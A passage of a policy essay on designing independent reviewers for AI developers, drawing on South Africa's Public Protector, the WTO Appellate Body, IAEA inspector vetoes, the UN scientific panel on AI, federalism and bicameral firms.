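South Africa's Public Protector investigates misconduct anywhere in the government. The constitution of 1996 requires other state bodies to protect the office's independence. It also sets the rules for choosing and removing the holder:

1. A committee of the National Assembly, on which parties sit in proportion to their seats, nominates a candidate.
2. At least 60 per cent of the Assembly's members must approve. That is 240 of the 400.
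3. The president makes the appointment, for a single term of seven years that cannot be renewed.
4. The Assembly can remove the Public Protector only for misconduct, incapacity or incompetence, and only with a two-thirds majority, or 267 votes.

The single term means that the Public Protector cannot hope for reappointment. The 60 per cent rule forces parties to compromise only when no party can reach 60 per cent alone. The governing African National Congress (ANC) won 249 seats in 2014, so for the next five years it could have approved a candidate without any opposition votes.

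In March 2014, the Public Protector, Thuli Madonsela, reported that President Jacob Zuma had unduly benefited from state-funded work on his private home at Nkandla. The work was meant to improve security but included a swimming pool and a cattle enclosure. According to the later judgment in *Economic Freedom Fighters v Speaker of the National Assembly and Others* (2016), published by AfricanLII, Madonsela told Zuma to have officials work out the reasonable cost of the non-security features and to pay part of it. He also had to reprimand the ministers involved and respond to the National Assembly within 14 days.

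Zuma did not pay, and the ANC majority in the Assembly accepted a minister's report that cleared him. This was the kind of party loyalty that worries Tushnet. Two opposition parties went to court. According to the Mail & Guardian, the Speaker of the Assembly argued that the Public Protector could only make recommendations.

On 31 March 2016, Chief Justice Mogoeng (2016), writing for a unanimous court, rejected that argument. The Constitutional Court of South Africa (2016) declared Madonsela's remedial action binding. Anyone who disagreed with such an order could ask a court to set it aside but could not ignore it. Zuma paid about 7.8 million rand that September, two and a half years after the report.

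Legal scholars disagree about the ruling. One critical note, *The powers of the South African public protector*, argues that the court ignored the constitution's text and history. Govender and Swanepoel (2020), in *The Powers of the Office of the Public Protector*, conclude that this and related judgments significantly changed the effect of the office's findings. The practical case for the ruling is strong, because Zuma had shown that a president could ignore a recommendation. But a binding remedy also makes a reviewer's mistakes more serious, because the person affected has to sue to escape them.

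### The removal of Busisiwe Mkhwebane

Busisiwe Mkhwebane, who succeeded Madonsela in October 2016, soon made such mistakes. She came from the State Security Agency, part of the government she would now review, and the largest opposition party voted against her appointment. In 2017 she went much too far by ordering a change to the constitutional mandate of the country's central bank, which had to go to court to get the order set aside. In 2019 a court also rejected her report on a dairy project in the Free State province, partly because she had failed to investigate the politicians involved.

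Her background alone does not explain this, because Madonsela had also worked for the government, in its justice department, and still challenged a sitting president. A ban on everyone with a career in the state would have excluded Madonsela, South Africa's most effective Public Protector. Two cases are too few to support a general rule, but they suggest that an appointing body should look closely at each candidate's record instead of relying on a ban.

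The Assembly removed Mkhwebane in September 2023 for misconduct and incompetence, by 318 votes to 34. By then the ANC had only 230 seats, so it needed opposition votes to reach two-thirds. The process had taken more than three years, and her term had about a month left. Strong protection from removal therefore prevented one party from dismissing her quickly, but it also kept an incompetent reviewer in her post for most of her term.

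The rules gave the Public Protector less protection before the final vote, because the president could suspend the office-holder once removal proceedings had begun. President Cyril Ramaphosa suspended Mkhwebane in June 2022, two days after she had sent him questions about a theft of foreign currency from his farm. A lower court found that the suspension might have been retaliation. The Constitutional Court disagreed and upheld the suspension in July 2023.

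Her deputy, Kholeka Gcaleka, took over the investigation and cleared Ramaphosa of breaking the ethics code. Later in 2023, the Assembly recommended Gcaleka for the permanent post and Ramaphosa appointed her. While she was investigating the president, she was an obvious candidate for a job that he and his party would help to fill. That gave her a reason to please them, which the single seven-year term was supposed to prevent, though it does not show that she went easy on him. A law on AI reviewers could close this gap by letting only a court suspend a reviewer and by barring temporary replacements from the permanent job.

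## Review bodies among sovereign states

South Africa's Constitutional Court could order a president to obey the Public Protector. Sovereign states usually have no court above them with that power, so a body that reviews them needs their consent to fill its seats or to send inspectors into their territory. The Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization (WTO), which heard appeals in trade disputes, stopped working because one member country blocked new appointments.

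### Seven judges chosen by consensus

The WTO's 166 members have agreed on rules for tariffs, subsidies and other trade policies. If one member accuses another of breaking them, a panel of trade experts hears the case. Until December 2019, either side could appeal to the Appellate Body, which could uphold, change or reverse the panel's legal findings. A government that lost had to withdraw the offending measure, offer compensation such as lower tariffs, or face retaliation such as higher duties on its exports.

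The Appellate Body had seven members, three of whom heard each case. Each member served a four-year term and could serve a second. The WTO's member governments made these appointments by consensus, so any one of them could block a new candidate or a second term.

*The World Trade Organization's (WTO's) Appellate Body* (Hart and Murrill, 2021) explains that the WTO's founders had deliberately removed a similar veto over rulings. Under the previous trade agreement, any country could block a ruling, including the country that had lost. From 1995, a ruling took effect unless every member objected, including the winner, but any member could still block the appointment of a judge.

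### The American objections

The fullest statement of the American case is USTR's *Report on the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization* (2020). (USTR is the Office of the United States Trade Representative, which conducts American trade policy.) Its main complaints about procedure were these:

- The WTO's rules say that an appeal may in no case take more than 90 days. From 2011 the Appellate Body routinely took longer without consulting the parties, and some appeals lasted over a year.
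- The Appellate Body wrote a rule, known as Rule 15, that let members finish their cases after their terms had expired. USTR argued that only the WTO's member governments could extend a term. It added that former members drew a stipend and a daily fee for as long as a case lasted, which gave them a reason to be slow.
- The rules limit appeals to questions of law, but the Appellate Body also reviewed panels' findings of fact, including findings about what a country's own laws meant.
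- It gave opinions on questions that it did not need to answer, then expected panels to follow its earlier interpretations unless they had "cogent reasons" not to.

In USTR's view, three people in Geneva were imposing rules on the United States that Congress had never approved. USTR also objected to the content of some rulings, including one that narrowed the meaning of "public body" and so made it harder for governments to act against subsidies that China and others channel through state-owned companies.

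The complaint about deadlines is the strongest, because the text allows no exceptions. The Appellate Body blamed the delays on complex cases and a shortage of staff. Those were good reasons to ask the member governments for more time, but they did not justify missing the deadlines without permission. Rule 15 is easier to defend, because the WTO's rules required the Appellate Body to draw up its own procedures and did not address what happens when a judge's term ends mid-case. Replacing a judge at that point would also have made the delays worse.

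Hart and Murrill also show that the United States complained after cases it had won. In 2011 it criticised a late ruling that upheld its duties on Chinese tyres, and in 2018 it objected to the role of former members in a case it had won over European subsidies to Airbus. This suggests that its complaints were not simply a reaction to losing. USTR also cites analyses in which up to about 90 per cent of the disputes that other countries pursued against the United States ended in a finding against it. These figures are weaker evidence and do not prove bias, because complainants can choose not to pursue weak cases.

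The Appellate Body's defenders replied that the agreements are vague and any tribunal has to interpret them. In 2016, all its living former members wrote that a government's disagreement with a ruling did not necessarily mean the judges had exceeded their mandate. They were right, but the United States had a real problem even if the judges acted in good faith. A legislature that dislikes how a court has read a statute can amend it. WTO members rarely agree on new rules, so they had little chance of correcting an interpretation that many of them thought was wrong.

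### How the Appellate Body lost its quorum

The United States opposed individual members of the WTO's Appellate Body before it began blocking all appointments. In 2011 the Obama administration declined to support a second term for Jennifer Hillman, whom the United States had nominated. In 2016 it blocked a second term for Seung Wha Chang, citing "abstract discussions" in his opinions. Members hoping for reappointment could see from Chang's case that they might lose their seats over a ruling.

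The WTO's members filled Chang's seat, but the Trump administration then blocked every appointment as terms ran out. Two more terms ended on 10 December 2019, which left one member in office, according to *U.S. Refusal to Appoint Members Renders WTO Appellate Body Unable to Hear* (2020). An appeal needs three members. The Biden administration continued to block appointments, and all seven seats are now empty. On 24 November 2026, Colombia proposed on behalf of 132 members to start filling them. It was the group's 102nd attempt, and the United States again refused, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026).

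Panels still hear cases, but the WTO cannot adopt a panel's ruling while an appeal is pending, and nobody can hear appeals because the United States has blocked the appointment of judges. This has restored every government's power to veto a ruling against it, by making what is called an "appeal into the void". The director of the WTO's legal affairs division had counted 25 such appeals by September 2026, four of them in the past year, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026). The United States made one itself in February, against a ruling on tax credits in its Inflation Reduction Act. Kanth (2026), in *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*, points out that Washington had blocked the appointments yet again at about the same time.

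In USTR's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026), American officials refuse to fill the seats on the WTO's Appellate Body, arguing that this would restore the conditions that caused the problems and that the body would repeat the same conduct. They say members must first consider whether a reformed system is possible at all. The other governments want to fill the seats now and negotiate reforms afterwards. Both positions are understandable, since the United States would lose most of its bargaining power once the seats were full, and until then the others have to negotiate without a working court of appeal.

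### How vetoes compound

A rule that gives every party a veto becomes hard to satisfy as the number of parties grows, even without a determined opponent. Suppose each party blocks a candidate with probability *q*, independently of the others. With *n* parties, the chance that nobody objects is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The table uses *q* = 0.1, meaning each party blocks one candidate in ten on average.

| Parties with a veto | Chance that a candidate passes | Average number of candidates needed per seat |
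|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81% | 1.2 |
| 5 | 59% | 1.7 |
| 20 | 12% | 8.2 |
| 166 | About 1 in 39 million | About 39 million |

The last row cannot describe the WTO, because the WTO filled its Appellate Body by consensus for two decades. If its 166 members objected independently, a candidate would have an even chance of approval only if each member blocked about one candidate in 240. Governments therefore either object very rarely or do not object independently of each other.

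Contrary to the assumption of independence, governments often object to the same people for the same reasons. If all 20 parties in the table objected to the same tenth of candidates, 90 per cent would pass, the same as with a single party. Governments also anticipate objections and nominate people unlikely to cause any. This raises the pass rate but tends to exclude anyone known for tough decisions, as Thomas's double approval would on a board for AI developers. A government whose candidate has failed may also block the next one in retaliation.

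The calculation also assumes that each candidate has an independent chance of approval. That is wrong if a government objects to the institution itself, because it will then block every candidate. The United States has objected to the Appellate Body in this way, so neither better candidates nor fewer members would have solved the problem.

Requiring more than one objection to block a candidate would help in both situations. With 20 parties and the same one-in-ten chance that each objects, a candidate's chance of approval rises from 12 per cent to 39 per cent if it takes two objections to block, and to 68 per cent if it takes three. If the candidate needs a two-thirds majority, or 14 votes, the chance is over 99 per cent. A government that opposes everyone then cannot block a candidate alone. But a powerful state that keeps losing votes may leave the agreement or ignore the rulings, and governments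 might not have accepted binding rulings without a veto over the judges.

### An arrangement among the willing

In 2020, the European Union and several other WTO members got around the American veto by creating the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA). WTO rules let two members settle a dispute by arbitration if both agree, and MPIA participants promise in advance to use it for appeals in their disputes with each other. The arrangement draws its arbitrators at random from a standing pool of ten, according to The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme*, so a government cannot pick a sympathetic one for its case.

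Cambodia joined the MPIA in September 2026, bringing it to 62 WTO members that together account for 60.4 per cent of world trade. The EU and its 27 member states make up 28 of the 62. Global Affairs Canada's *Joint statement by WTO Members participating in the MPIA* (2026) lists China, Japan, Brazil and the United Kingdom among the participants, but not the United States or India.

The figure for trade probably overstates what the arrangement covers. If it counts everything the participants trade, it includes their trade with countries outside the MPIA, which can still block a ruling by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which is unable to hear appeals. If participants chose their trading partners without regard to membership, only about 36 per cent of world trade (0.604 × 0.604) would be between two participants.

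Sumana and Van den Bossche (2025), in *The MPIA and the Future of WTO Dispute Settlement*, expect the Appellate Body to remain out of action for years and hope that every WTO member will eventually join the MPIA. Van den Bossche sat on the Appellate Body, and the United States criticised him and other members for working after their terms had expired. AI developers that accept randomly assigned reviewers could make a similar pact without waiting for their rivals. The pact would not bind a developer that refused to join, and that developer might be the one that most needs review.

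### How a state can refuse a nuclear inspector

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) gives each state a narrower veto. Its inspectors check that states without nuclear weapons are not diverting nuclear material to make them. Under the agency's standard safeguards agreement, which dates from the early 1970s, an inspector needs the consent of the state concerned:

1. The agency's director general proposes an inspector in writing and gives the person's name, nationality and qualifications.
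2. The state has 30 days to accept or refuse. If it accepts, the director general can designate the inspector for that state.
3. The state can also object at any time after the designation. The agency must then propose someone else.
4. If repeated refusals would impede inspections, the director general can take the matter to the agency's Board of Governors, which has 35 member countries, "with a view to appropriate action".

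Many states have also signed an Additional Protocol that changes the second step. Under the protocol, an inspector counts as designated unless the state objects within three months, so a government cannot delay an appointment by failing to answer.

The agreement does not define "appropriate action". The Board can call on the state to cooperate. If it concludes that the agency can no longer verify that nuclear material is in peaceful use, it can report the state to the UN Security Council and cut off the agency's assistance. But five countries have a veto in the Security Council, so a state with an ally among them may escape any penalty.

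In September 2023, Iran used its right to object and withdrew the designation of several experienced inspectors, soon after it had removed another. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, said in *IAEA Director General's Statement on Verification in Iran* (2023) that they were experts in uranium enrichment, the process that can turn reactor fuel into material for a bomb, and had done essential work at Iran's enrichment plants. He said Iran had removed about a third of the core group of the agency's most experienced inspectors there, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran withdraws further IAEA inspector designations*.

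Iran's foreign ministry described the inspectors' exclusion as retaliation for "political abuses" by the United States, France, Germany and Britain, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA blasts Iran over latest inspector exclusion* (2023). The ministry did not accuse the inspectors of poor work, and more careful work would not have kept them in their posts.

Grossi called the decision disproportionate and unprecedented, and in November he told reporters it was a "very serious blow" to the agency's work (Reuters, *Iran's barring of inspectors is serious blow to IAEA's work, Grossi says*, 2023). But the agency accepted that Iran was allowed to withdraw designations, and the Board took no action at its November meeting (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Condemns Iran for Failure to Cooperate*).

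A state cannot choose its inspectors under these rules, but it can reject the ones it doesn't want. Suppose the agency has 12 people who understand enrichment, and a state rejects the four who ask the hardest questions. The agency can replace them, but the team will have lost the people most likely to notice something hidden. The remaining eight will also know that they may be rejected if they press too hard.

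The IAEA has reason to let states object to inspectors, because a government may suspect, perhaps correctly, that a particular inspector is a spy. Limiting unexplained objections would allow for this while leaving the agency more control over whom it sends. In American jury trials, lawyers can reject a few jurors without giving a reason but must justify any further objections to the judge. A state could similarly reject, say, one inspector a year without giving a reason and have to justify any further objections to the Board.

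### The UN's scientific panel on AI

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI does not inspect anyone. It summarises existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects in an annual report, and its mandate excludes military uses. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) sets out how to choose its 40 members:

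1. The UN secretary-general publishes criteria and invites candidates. Governments can also nominate people.
2. Every candidate discloses financial, professional and personal interests that could affect their impartiality. Those who join the panel must keep these disclosures up to date.
3. The secretary-general recommends a list of 40, based on expertise and a balance of disciplines, regions and genders. No more than two people may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot serve.
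4. The General Assembly appoints the members for three years. They serve in a personal capacity, so they do not represent their governments.

There were more than 2,600 candidates, or about 65 for each seat. Two UN agencies and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies reviewed them, according to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. The secretary-general had most of the appointing power because he sent the Assembly exactly as many names as there were seats. Canada's prime minister, by contrast, normally gets five names for each Senate vacancy.

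The General Assembly appointed all 40 panel members on 12 February 2026. UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* reports that the United States asked for a recorded vote and that the panel faced an objection that it went beyond the UN's mandate. A single objection would have stopped the appointments at the WTO, but the General Assembly can decide by majority, so the panel went ahead.

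The limit on nationality gives any country at most 5 per cent of the seats, the same share as on the EU's Scientific Panel. The United States and China, home to most of the leading developers, can together have at most four of the 40 members. The limit on affiliation prevents any one company or university from filling the panel, but it would still allow twenty AI companies to fill it with two members each.

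All the members' terms end on 11 February 2029. The resolution has no procedure for removing a member and does not address reappointment. However, the Assembly may reconsider the panel's terms of reference at its 2027–28 session, while the first members are still in office. A government that dislikes the panel's reports could then try to narrow the panel's mandate, but would need other governments to agree.

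### Whose evidence the panel uses

Five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden criticized the panel's preliminary report in July 2026. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) note that the panel warns about developers assessing the safety of their own systems, but relies heavily on evidence from developers or people close to them for its claims about what AI can do. This evidence includes benchmark scores and estimates of how quickly the tasks that AI agents can complete are getting longer. The researchers think the panel should have explained how it corrected for this reliance.

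The criticism is fair, but part of the problem comes from the panel's mandate, which allows it only to synthesise existing research and gives it no right to test models or demand records. Developers know far more about their newest models than anyone else, so a report that left out their evidence would soon be out of date. "Close to developers" also covers very different sources. METR, which publishes estimates of this kind, accepts no payment for assessing risk but needs developers to give it access. The panel could help readers by stating, for each important claim, who produced the evidence and whether anyone outside the developer had repeated the test.

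Tucker and colleagues also found no published declarations of the members' interests. The Assembly's resolution requires candidates and members to disclose conflicts but does not require the UN to publish what they disclose. Among other scientific bodies, the European Medicines Agency publishes individual declarations in a searchable database, while the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has a committee review them in confidence. Publication seems better for the AI panel, because outsiders cannot otherwise tell whether a member who plays down a risk has shares in the company responsible for it.

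The panel depends on voluntary contributions. Its report lists the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private donor, as contributors, but does not give the amounts or conditions. Omidyar Network has also funded Tech Policy Press, which published the criticism. The Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which helped review the candidates, also provides the panel's secretariat and has its own policy goals. Tucker and colleagues do not claim any of this amounts to capture. They want pooled funding, so that no government pays for a particular piece of work, and a clear separation between the scientists and the secretariat.

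They are also unsure whether governments will be able to change the panel's text. At the IPCC, governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. If the AI panel did the same, states that could not keep a scientist off the panel might still remove that scientist's conclusions from the summary.

### What a state can do to a reviewer it dislikes

The three bodies leave an unhappy government with very different options.

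| Body | Before appointment | After appointment | When the findings arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| WTO Appellate Body | Block any candidate | Refuse a second term, but not dismiss a judge during a term | Since 2019, appeal a panel's ruling into the void |
| IAEA inspectors | Refuse any inspector proposed for its own territory | Withdraw consent at any time | Dispute them, at the risk that the Board reports it to the Security Council |
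| UN panel on AI | Nominate others and vote against the list | Withhold voluntary funding, or seek a narrower mandate in 2027–28 | Ignore them |

The UN panel's members are the best protected from any single government, but governments also have the least reason to attack the panel, because its reports are not binding and it cannot enter a laboratory. If its findings could stop a company from releasing a model, governments might have insisted on a veto over its members.

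Vetoes also differ in how much damage they do. Iran's objection removed inspectors from Iran but left the agency free to send them elsewhere. The American veto ended appeals to the Appellate Body for all 166 members, even in disputes that didn't involve the United States. It also hurt the United States, which has filed more WTO complaints than any other member and can no longer rely on winning a binding ruling. A state that rejects inspectors assigned to it suffers no such loss, which makes a narrow veto more tempting to use.

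An international body for inspecting AI developers could limit the harm from states rejecting inspectors by appointing a common pool by majority vote and drawing a team at random for each visit. Each state could reject a limited number of people from the team drawn for it. After that, it would have to admit the next inspectors drawn or openly refuse the inspection. Other governments would at least recognise a refusal more easily than the gradual loss of the best inspectors.

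## Where the comparison with a federation fails

Rival states and rival developers face a similar problem when they set up a common reviewer. Each wants the others inspected, and none will accept an inspector that a competitor controls. The American states had much the same problem in 1787, when they needed a common government but the small states feared that the large ones would run it. They settled on a legislature with two seats for every state in one house and seats allotted by population in the other.

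An AI review body could copy a federation's two-house legislature. Each developer, or each government in an international version, would have one seat in the first house. Independent members would fill the second, and every decision would need a majority in both. No single developer or government could control the body. The first house could not weaken the rules without the independent members' consent, and they could not impose a rule that most of the first house thought unworkable.

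However, the design assumes that the members resemble the states of a federation. A federation is a political community whose members accept that common institutions have the right to bind them. Its central government also makes law that applies directly to citizens.

### Madison applied to AI

Writers on AI borrow Madison's checks and balances more often than they borrow the federation itself. *The Enlightened Absolutists* (2026), by a political economist who has worked on content oversight at Meta, compares Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models to the reforms of Frederick the Great of Prussia. Frederick held liberal views, but nothing bound his successors to them. Anthropic is similarly free to rewrite its constitution, which it also interprets and enforces. The essay recommends an outside board of five to seven members that could delay any release by 90 days. A petition from employees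 could also trigger the delay.

The essay argues that limits on power must be self-enforcing, so that powerful people have their own reasons to respect them. Its example is England after 1688, where the king needed Parliament's consent to raise taxes and risked removal if he defied it. The proposed board would control neither Anthropic's money nor its chief executive's job. It would have a contract, which has force only because Anthropic operates in a country whose courts enforce contracts.

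*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes a "Madisonian architecture" that balances people, states, companies and AI systems against each other. It treats some AI systems as actors because they affect society, but does not claim that they are conscious. Local communities could refuse the use of an AI system in their area, and central oversight bodies could demand evidence. The paper acknowledges that these mechanisms presuppose liberal-democratic states. Internationally, it suggests treaties and standards bodies with overlapping responsibilities.

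Two other writers use the American founding to argue about who should regulate AI within the United States. Frazier, in *A First Principles Resolution to Distribution of AI Policy Authority*, wants the federal government alone to regulate how companies develop frontier models. A developer cannot afford a separate training run for every state, so a Californian rule on training would affect people who cannot vote in California. The American Conservative's *Constitutional Intelligence* argues instead that states should make their own AI policies as a check on Washington. Both writers can take for granted that citizens vote in state and federal elections.

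*The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) calls for AI systems run by local stewards, "a federation rather than a platform". It argues that people who can take their data and leave are citizens, while those who cannot are subjects. A right to leave is good for users but bad for the members of a review body, because a developer could escape review by leaving after a critical report. American states have no such right, since the Supreme Court ruled in 1869 that a state cannot secede unilaterally.

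### What the Articles of Confederation lacked

The American federation has five features that matter for a review body:

- Citizens belong to both levels. A Virginian votes for the state legislature and for Congress, and must obey the laws of both.
- Federal courts make rulings that the states obey.
- The federal government raises its own revenue.
- Everyone knows which states are members.
- No member can easily leave.

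From 1781 to 1789, under the Articles of Confederation, the United States largely lacked the first three. Each state had one vote in a single-chamber Congress and could recall its delegates at any time. Congress could not tax anyone. It sent the states bills, known as requisitions, but could not make them pay.

The states often didn't pay what Congress requested. In August 1786, Congress asked them for about $3.8 million and, according to the legal scholar Calvin Johnson, collected $663. Earlier that year, New Jersey had refused to pay its share of a previous requisition until New York accepted a federal duty on imports. Many of New Jersey's imports came through New York, which kept the customs revenue. New Jersey had a fair complaint, but its refusal left Congress with even less money.

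Congress could not fix this by itself, because every state legislature had to approve any amendment to the Articles. In 1781 it proposed a 5 per cent duty on imports. Rhode Island, with less than 2 per cent of the country's population, blocked it the following year. A second attempt failed in 1786 because New York attached conditions that Congress would not accept.

Judgments were also hard to enforce. In 1778, before the Articles took effect, a committee of Congress that heard appeals about captured ships ruled for Gideon Olmstead. He was a Connecticut sailor who had helped seize the British sloop *Active*, and Pennsylvania refused to hand over his share of the proceeds. The Supreme Court ruled for him in 1809, but the governor of Pennsylvania sent militia to keep a federal marshal away before Olmstead finally got his money.

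Alexander Hamilton blamed the failure of the Articles of Confederation on laws that applied to states instead of individuals. A court can fine a merchant who evades customs, but forcing a whole state to pay may require an army. The new Constitution therefore let Congress tax people directly. It also avoided the Articles' unanimity rule by taking effect among the ratifying states once there were nine of them. Rhode Island did not ratify until May 1790, just after the Senate voted to cut off its trade with the other states.

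The White House Accord gives AI review even less support than the Articles gave Congress. Görgen (2026) points out in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that no public authority receives the auditors' reports. Under the Articles, a state that withheld its money at least had a Congress to answer to.

### Why a developer's seat differs from a state's

The Philadelphia convention approved equal votes for the states in the Senate on 16 July 1787, by five states to four, with Massachusetts divided. Madison had fought the idea, and later defended it as a necessary compromise rather than a principle. Opponents could accept it partly because states with more people got more seats in the House of Representatives. Frazier overlooks this when he writes that Virginia had no more authority to steer national affairs than Delaware. Virginia had ten seats in the first House and Delaware had one,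 though he is right that neither state could make laws for the other.

Equal votes also recognised communities that already governed themselves. Delaware's senators, originally chosen by its legislature, represented a people with its own laws and elections. An Anthropic representative would speak for a company whose directors are chosen by its stockholders and a trust. Anthropic's customers are not a people either, since many of them also use other companies' models, and a person harmed by a model may not be a customer of any developer.

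The list of developers is also unstable. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start the company in 2021. Companies can change their legal home, as Tesla did in 2024, from Delaware to Texas. They can also own parts of each other. In 2025 Google held about 14 per cent of Anthropic while building rival models, and Microsoft, which already held a large stake in OpenAI, agreed to invest in Anthropic.

States can merge or split too, but the American Constitution requires the consent of Congress and of the state legislatures involved. If Virginia and Maryland became one state, they would have two senators instead of four. Companies under one owner can remain legally separate, and would have good reason to if each had a seat on a review board.

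Suppose five developers, A to E, each have one seat on a board that decides by simple majority. If each is equally likely to vote yes or no, A's vote decides the outcome when the other four split evenly, which happens in 6 of 16 cases. If one owner then buys both D and E and casts their votes together, the owner decides the outcome in the 6 of 8 cases where A, B and C don't all agree. A's vote now decides the outcome only in the 2 of 8 cases where B and C both oppose the owner.

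| Votes needed | Each developer before the purchase | The owner of D and E | A, B or C after the purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five | 37.5% | 75% | 25% |
| Four of five | 25% | 50% | 25% |

*Chance of casting the deciding vote*

With a simple majority, the new owner has twice as many seats as A but is three times as likely to decide a vote. If decisions need four votes, the owner alone can block any of them. A house of independent members would stop the owner from passing weak rules but could not make the developers' house approve strong ones.

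Giving each owner one seat would solve this case. The board would then have four seats and might tie, but the bigger problem is deciding what counts as one owner. If the threshold were 25 per cent, an investor with 24 per cent of two developers might influence both while they kept separate seats. States in a federation don't raise this problem because no one can buy shares in them. Thomas's plan for developers to elect their representatives together avoids assigning seats to companies, but an owner of two developers would still vote twice unless the law prevented it.

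Rival companies also have a motive to cooperate to keep prices high, so antitrust law generally forbids them to agree to hold back products. A house of developers that decided when models may be released would be making such agreements. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the large AI companies' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. The companies may sincerely want to slow down for safety, but a public agency would need the power to reject their agreements, because outsiders cannot easily tell a safety delay from a commercial one.

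### Ferreras's case for a two-house firm

The sociologist Isabelle Ferreras thinks a firm has more in common with a state than this suggests. In *Democratizing the Corporation* (2023), she distinguishes the corporation, a legal vehicle that organises shareholders, from the firm, which also includes the people who work there, whom she calls "labor investors". The firm's decisions govern much of their lives, yet usually only those who invest capital choose who governs it.

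Her remedy, economic bicameralism, has four parts:

1. The board of directors becomes a house that represents capital investors.
2. Workers elect a second house.
3. The two houses appoint the top managers together and can hold them to account.
4. Managers need a majority in each house for the rules that govern the firm, so either house can veto them.

Ferreras takes the idea from political history, including the Roman tribunes, who could veto decisions on behalf of the common people, and the House of Commons, which came to share power with the Lords. German law already gives workers half the seats on the supervisory boards of the largest companies. She considers this insufficient because the shareholders' side can choose the chair, who breaks ties.

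In *In Defense of Workplace Democracy*, Landemore and Ferreras (2016) consider six objections to comparing firms with states: the two have different purposes, shareholders have property rights, workers consent to their contracts, workers can leave, workers lack expertise, and firms are more fragile than states. They find none convincing. Ferreras answers the property objection by arguing that shareholders own shares, but nobody owns the corporation. She answers the objection that workers can leave by noting that a shareholder can sell and lose no more than the investment, whereas a worker who changes jobs may have to move house or retrain, and could end up in debt.

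Philosophers who reject the comparison reply that a firm, unlike a state, does not have final authority. Daniel Jacob and Christian Neuhäuser argue that citizens already control firms through the laws of a democratic state, and that good regulation and a real chance to leave may protect workers well enough. The difference in authority is important for AI review because a worker or a victim can take a company to court, while there is no comparable authority above most states. However, it does not show that workers should have no vote.

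Other critics accept much of the proposal but see practical problems. The economist Marc Fleurbaey, in *Workplace Democracy, the Bicameral Firm, and Stakeholder Theory*, warns of gridlock between the two houses and asks what would count as good management once shareholders no longer come first. On gridlock, Ferreras replies that both houses want the firm to survive. At an AI developer, a deadlock over whether to release a model would make the public safer for the time being, but a deadlock over whether to pay for better security would not.

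It is also unclear who should vote. *Migration and demos in the democratic firm* (2023), which draws on a case study of a worker-owned firm, argues that workplace democracy raises new questions about who counts as one of the firm's people and about workers who cross its boundaries. Ferreras would include some subcontractors and sees good reasons to include social media users who supply a platform's content. By the same reasoning, an AI developer might have to include the contractors who rate its models' answers, and perhaps users whose conversations it trains on.

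Even if Ferreras is right about all this, her argument supports a second house inside each developer, not a federation of developers. She gives workers a house because the firm governs them directly. She wants the state to protect customers and affected communities from outside the firm, though she thinks workers would often speak for them. The most serious risks of AI fall mostly on people who do not work for the developer. Employees may spot a danger before anyone else, and a vote would help them act on it, though some would also be concerned about the value of their shares.

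### Peoples who govern together but not as one

The comparison with a federation fits states better than companies, because states represent peoples. European lawyers and philosophers have argued for decades about whether several peoples can make binding decisions together without first becoming a single people.

In June 2009, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled on the Treaty of Lisbon, which gave the EU's institutions more power. The court accepted the treaty but made Germany strengthen its parliament's role in EU decisions before ratifying it. It held that the EU was an association of sovereign states and that the European Parliament did not represent a single European people. It noted that a member elected in Malta represented about 67,000 people, compared with about 857,000 for one elected in Germany. The court said that federations generally accept such inequality only in a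 second chamber, alongside a first chamber that represents citizens equally.

The court concluded that member states must keep enough control over matters such as criminal law, military force and public spending for national democracy to remain meaningful. Germany could join a European federal state only if its own people decided to.

By the court's reasoning, an international AI body with one seat per government would have a weak claim to bind anyone by majority vote, because a resident of Malta would count more than 2,000 times as much as a resident of India. The American bargain balanced equal seats for states with a house based on population. A second house of independent experts would not provide that balance, because experts do not represent anyone.

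The political theorist Kalypso Nicolaïdis offers an alternative she calls "demoicracy", from *demoi*, the Greek plural of "people". In her view, the EU is a union of peoples who govern together but not as one. She thinks it does not need to become a single nation, and that a common government that treated it as one would be a mistake. The philosopher Francis Cheneval has worked out principles for such a union. Under these principles, each people keeps control over joining, leaving and the basic rules. Common institutions must respect the equality of both citizens and peoples, and a citizen of one member state has rights in the others.

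The court and these theorists agree that there is no single European people, but the court wants democratic legitimacy to come mainly through national parliaments, while Nicolaïdis and Cheneval think the peoples can also create it together. EU practice gives the theorists some support, since governments regularly lose majority votes in the EU's Council and still apply the resulting laws. But they do so in a system where national courts enforce EU law, all members contribute to a common budget, and only democracies can join. The United States and China share none of these arrangements, and Cheneval developed his theory for liberal democracies. Demoicracy might suit an AI review body run by European states, but it offers little help with a body that has to include both leading AI powers.

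The right to leave is also harder to accept in AI safety than in a trading bloc. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a state withdraw after three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. An AI treaty could at least require states to keep admitting inspectors during a longer notice period, so that a government could not shut them out as soon as they found a problem.

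### Assurance without a world government

Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, argue in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026) that countries can slow AI development without a common government. They compare the AI race to a stag hunt. Hunters who stay together catch a stag and eat well. A hunter who leaves to chase a hare gets a small but certain meal, and the others go hungry. Every hunter prefers a share of the stag, so each will stay if they trust the others to stay.

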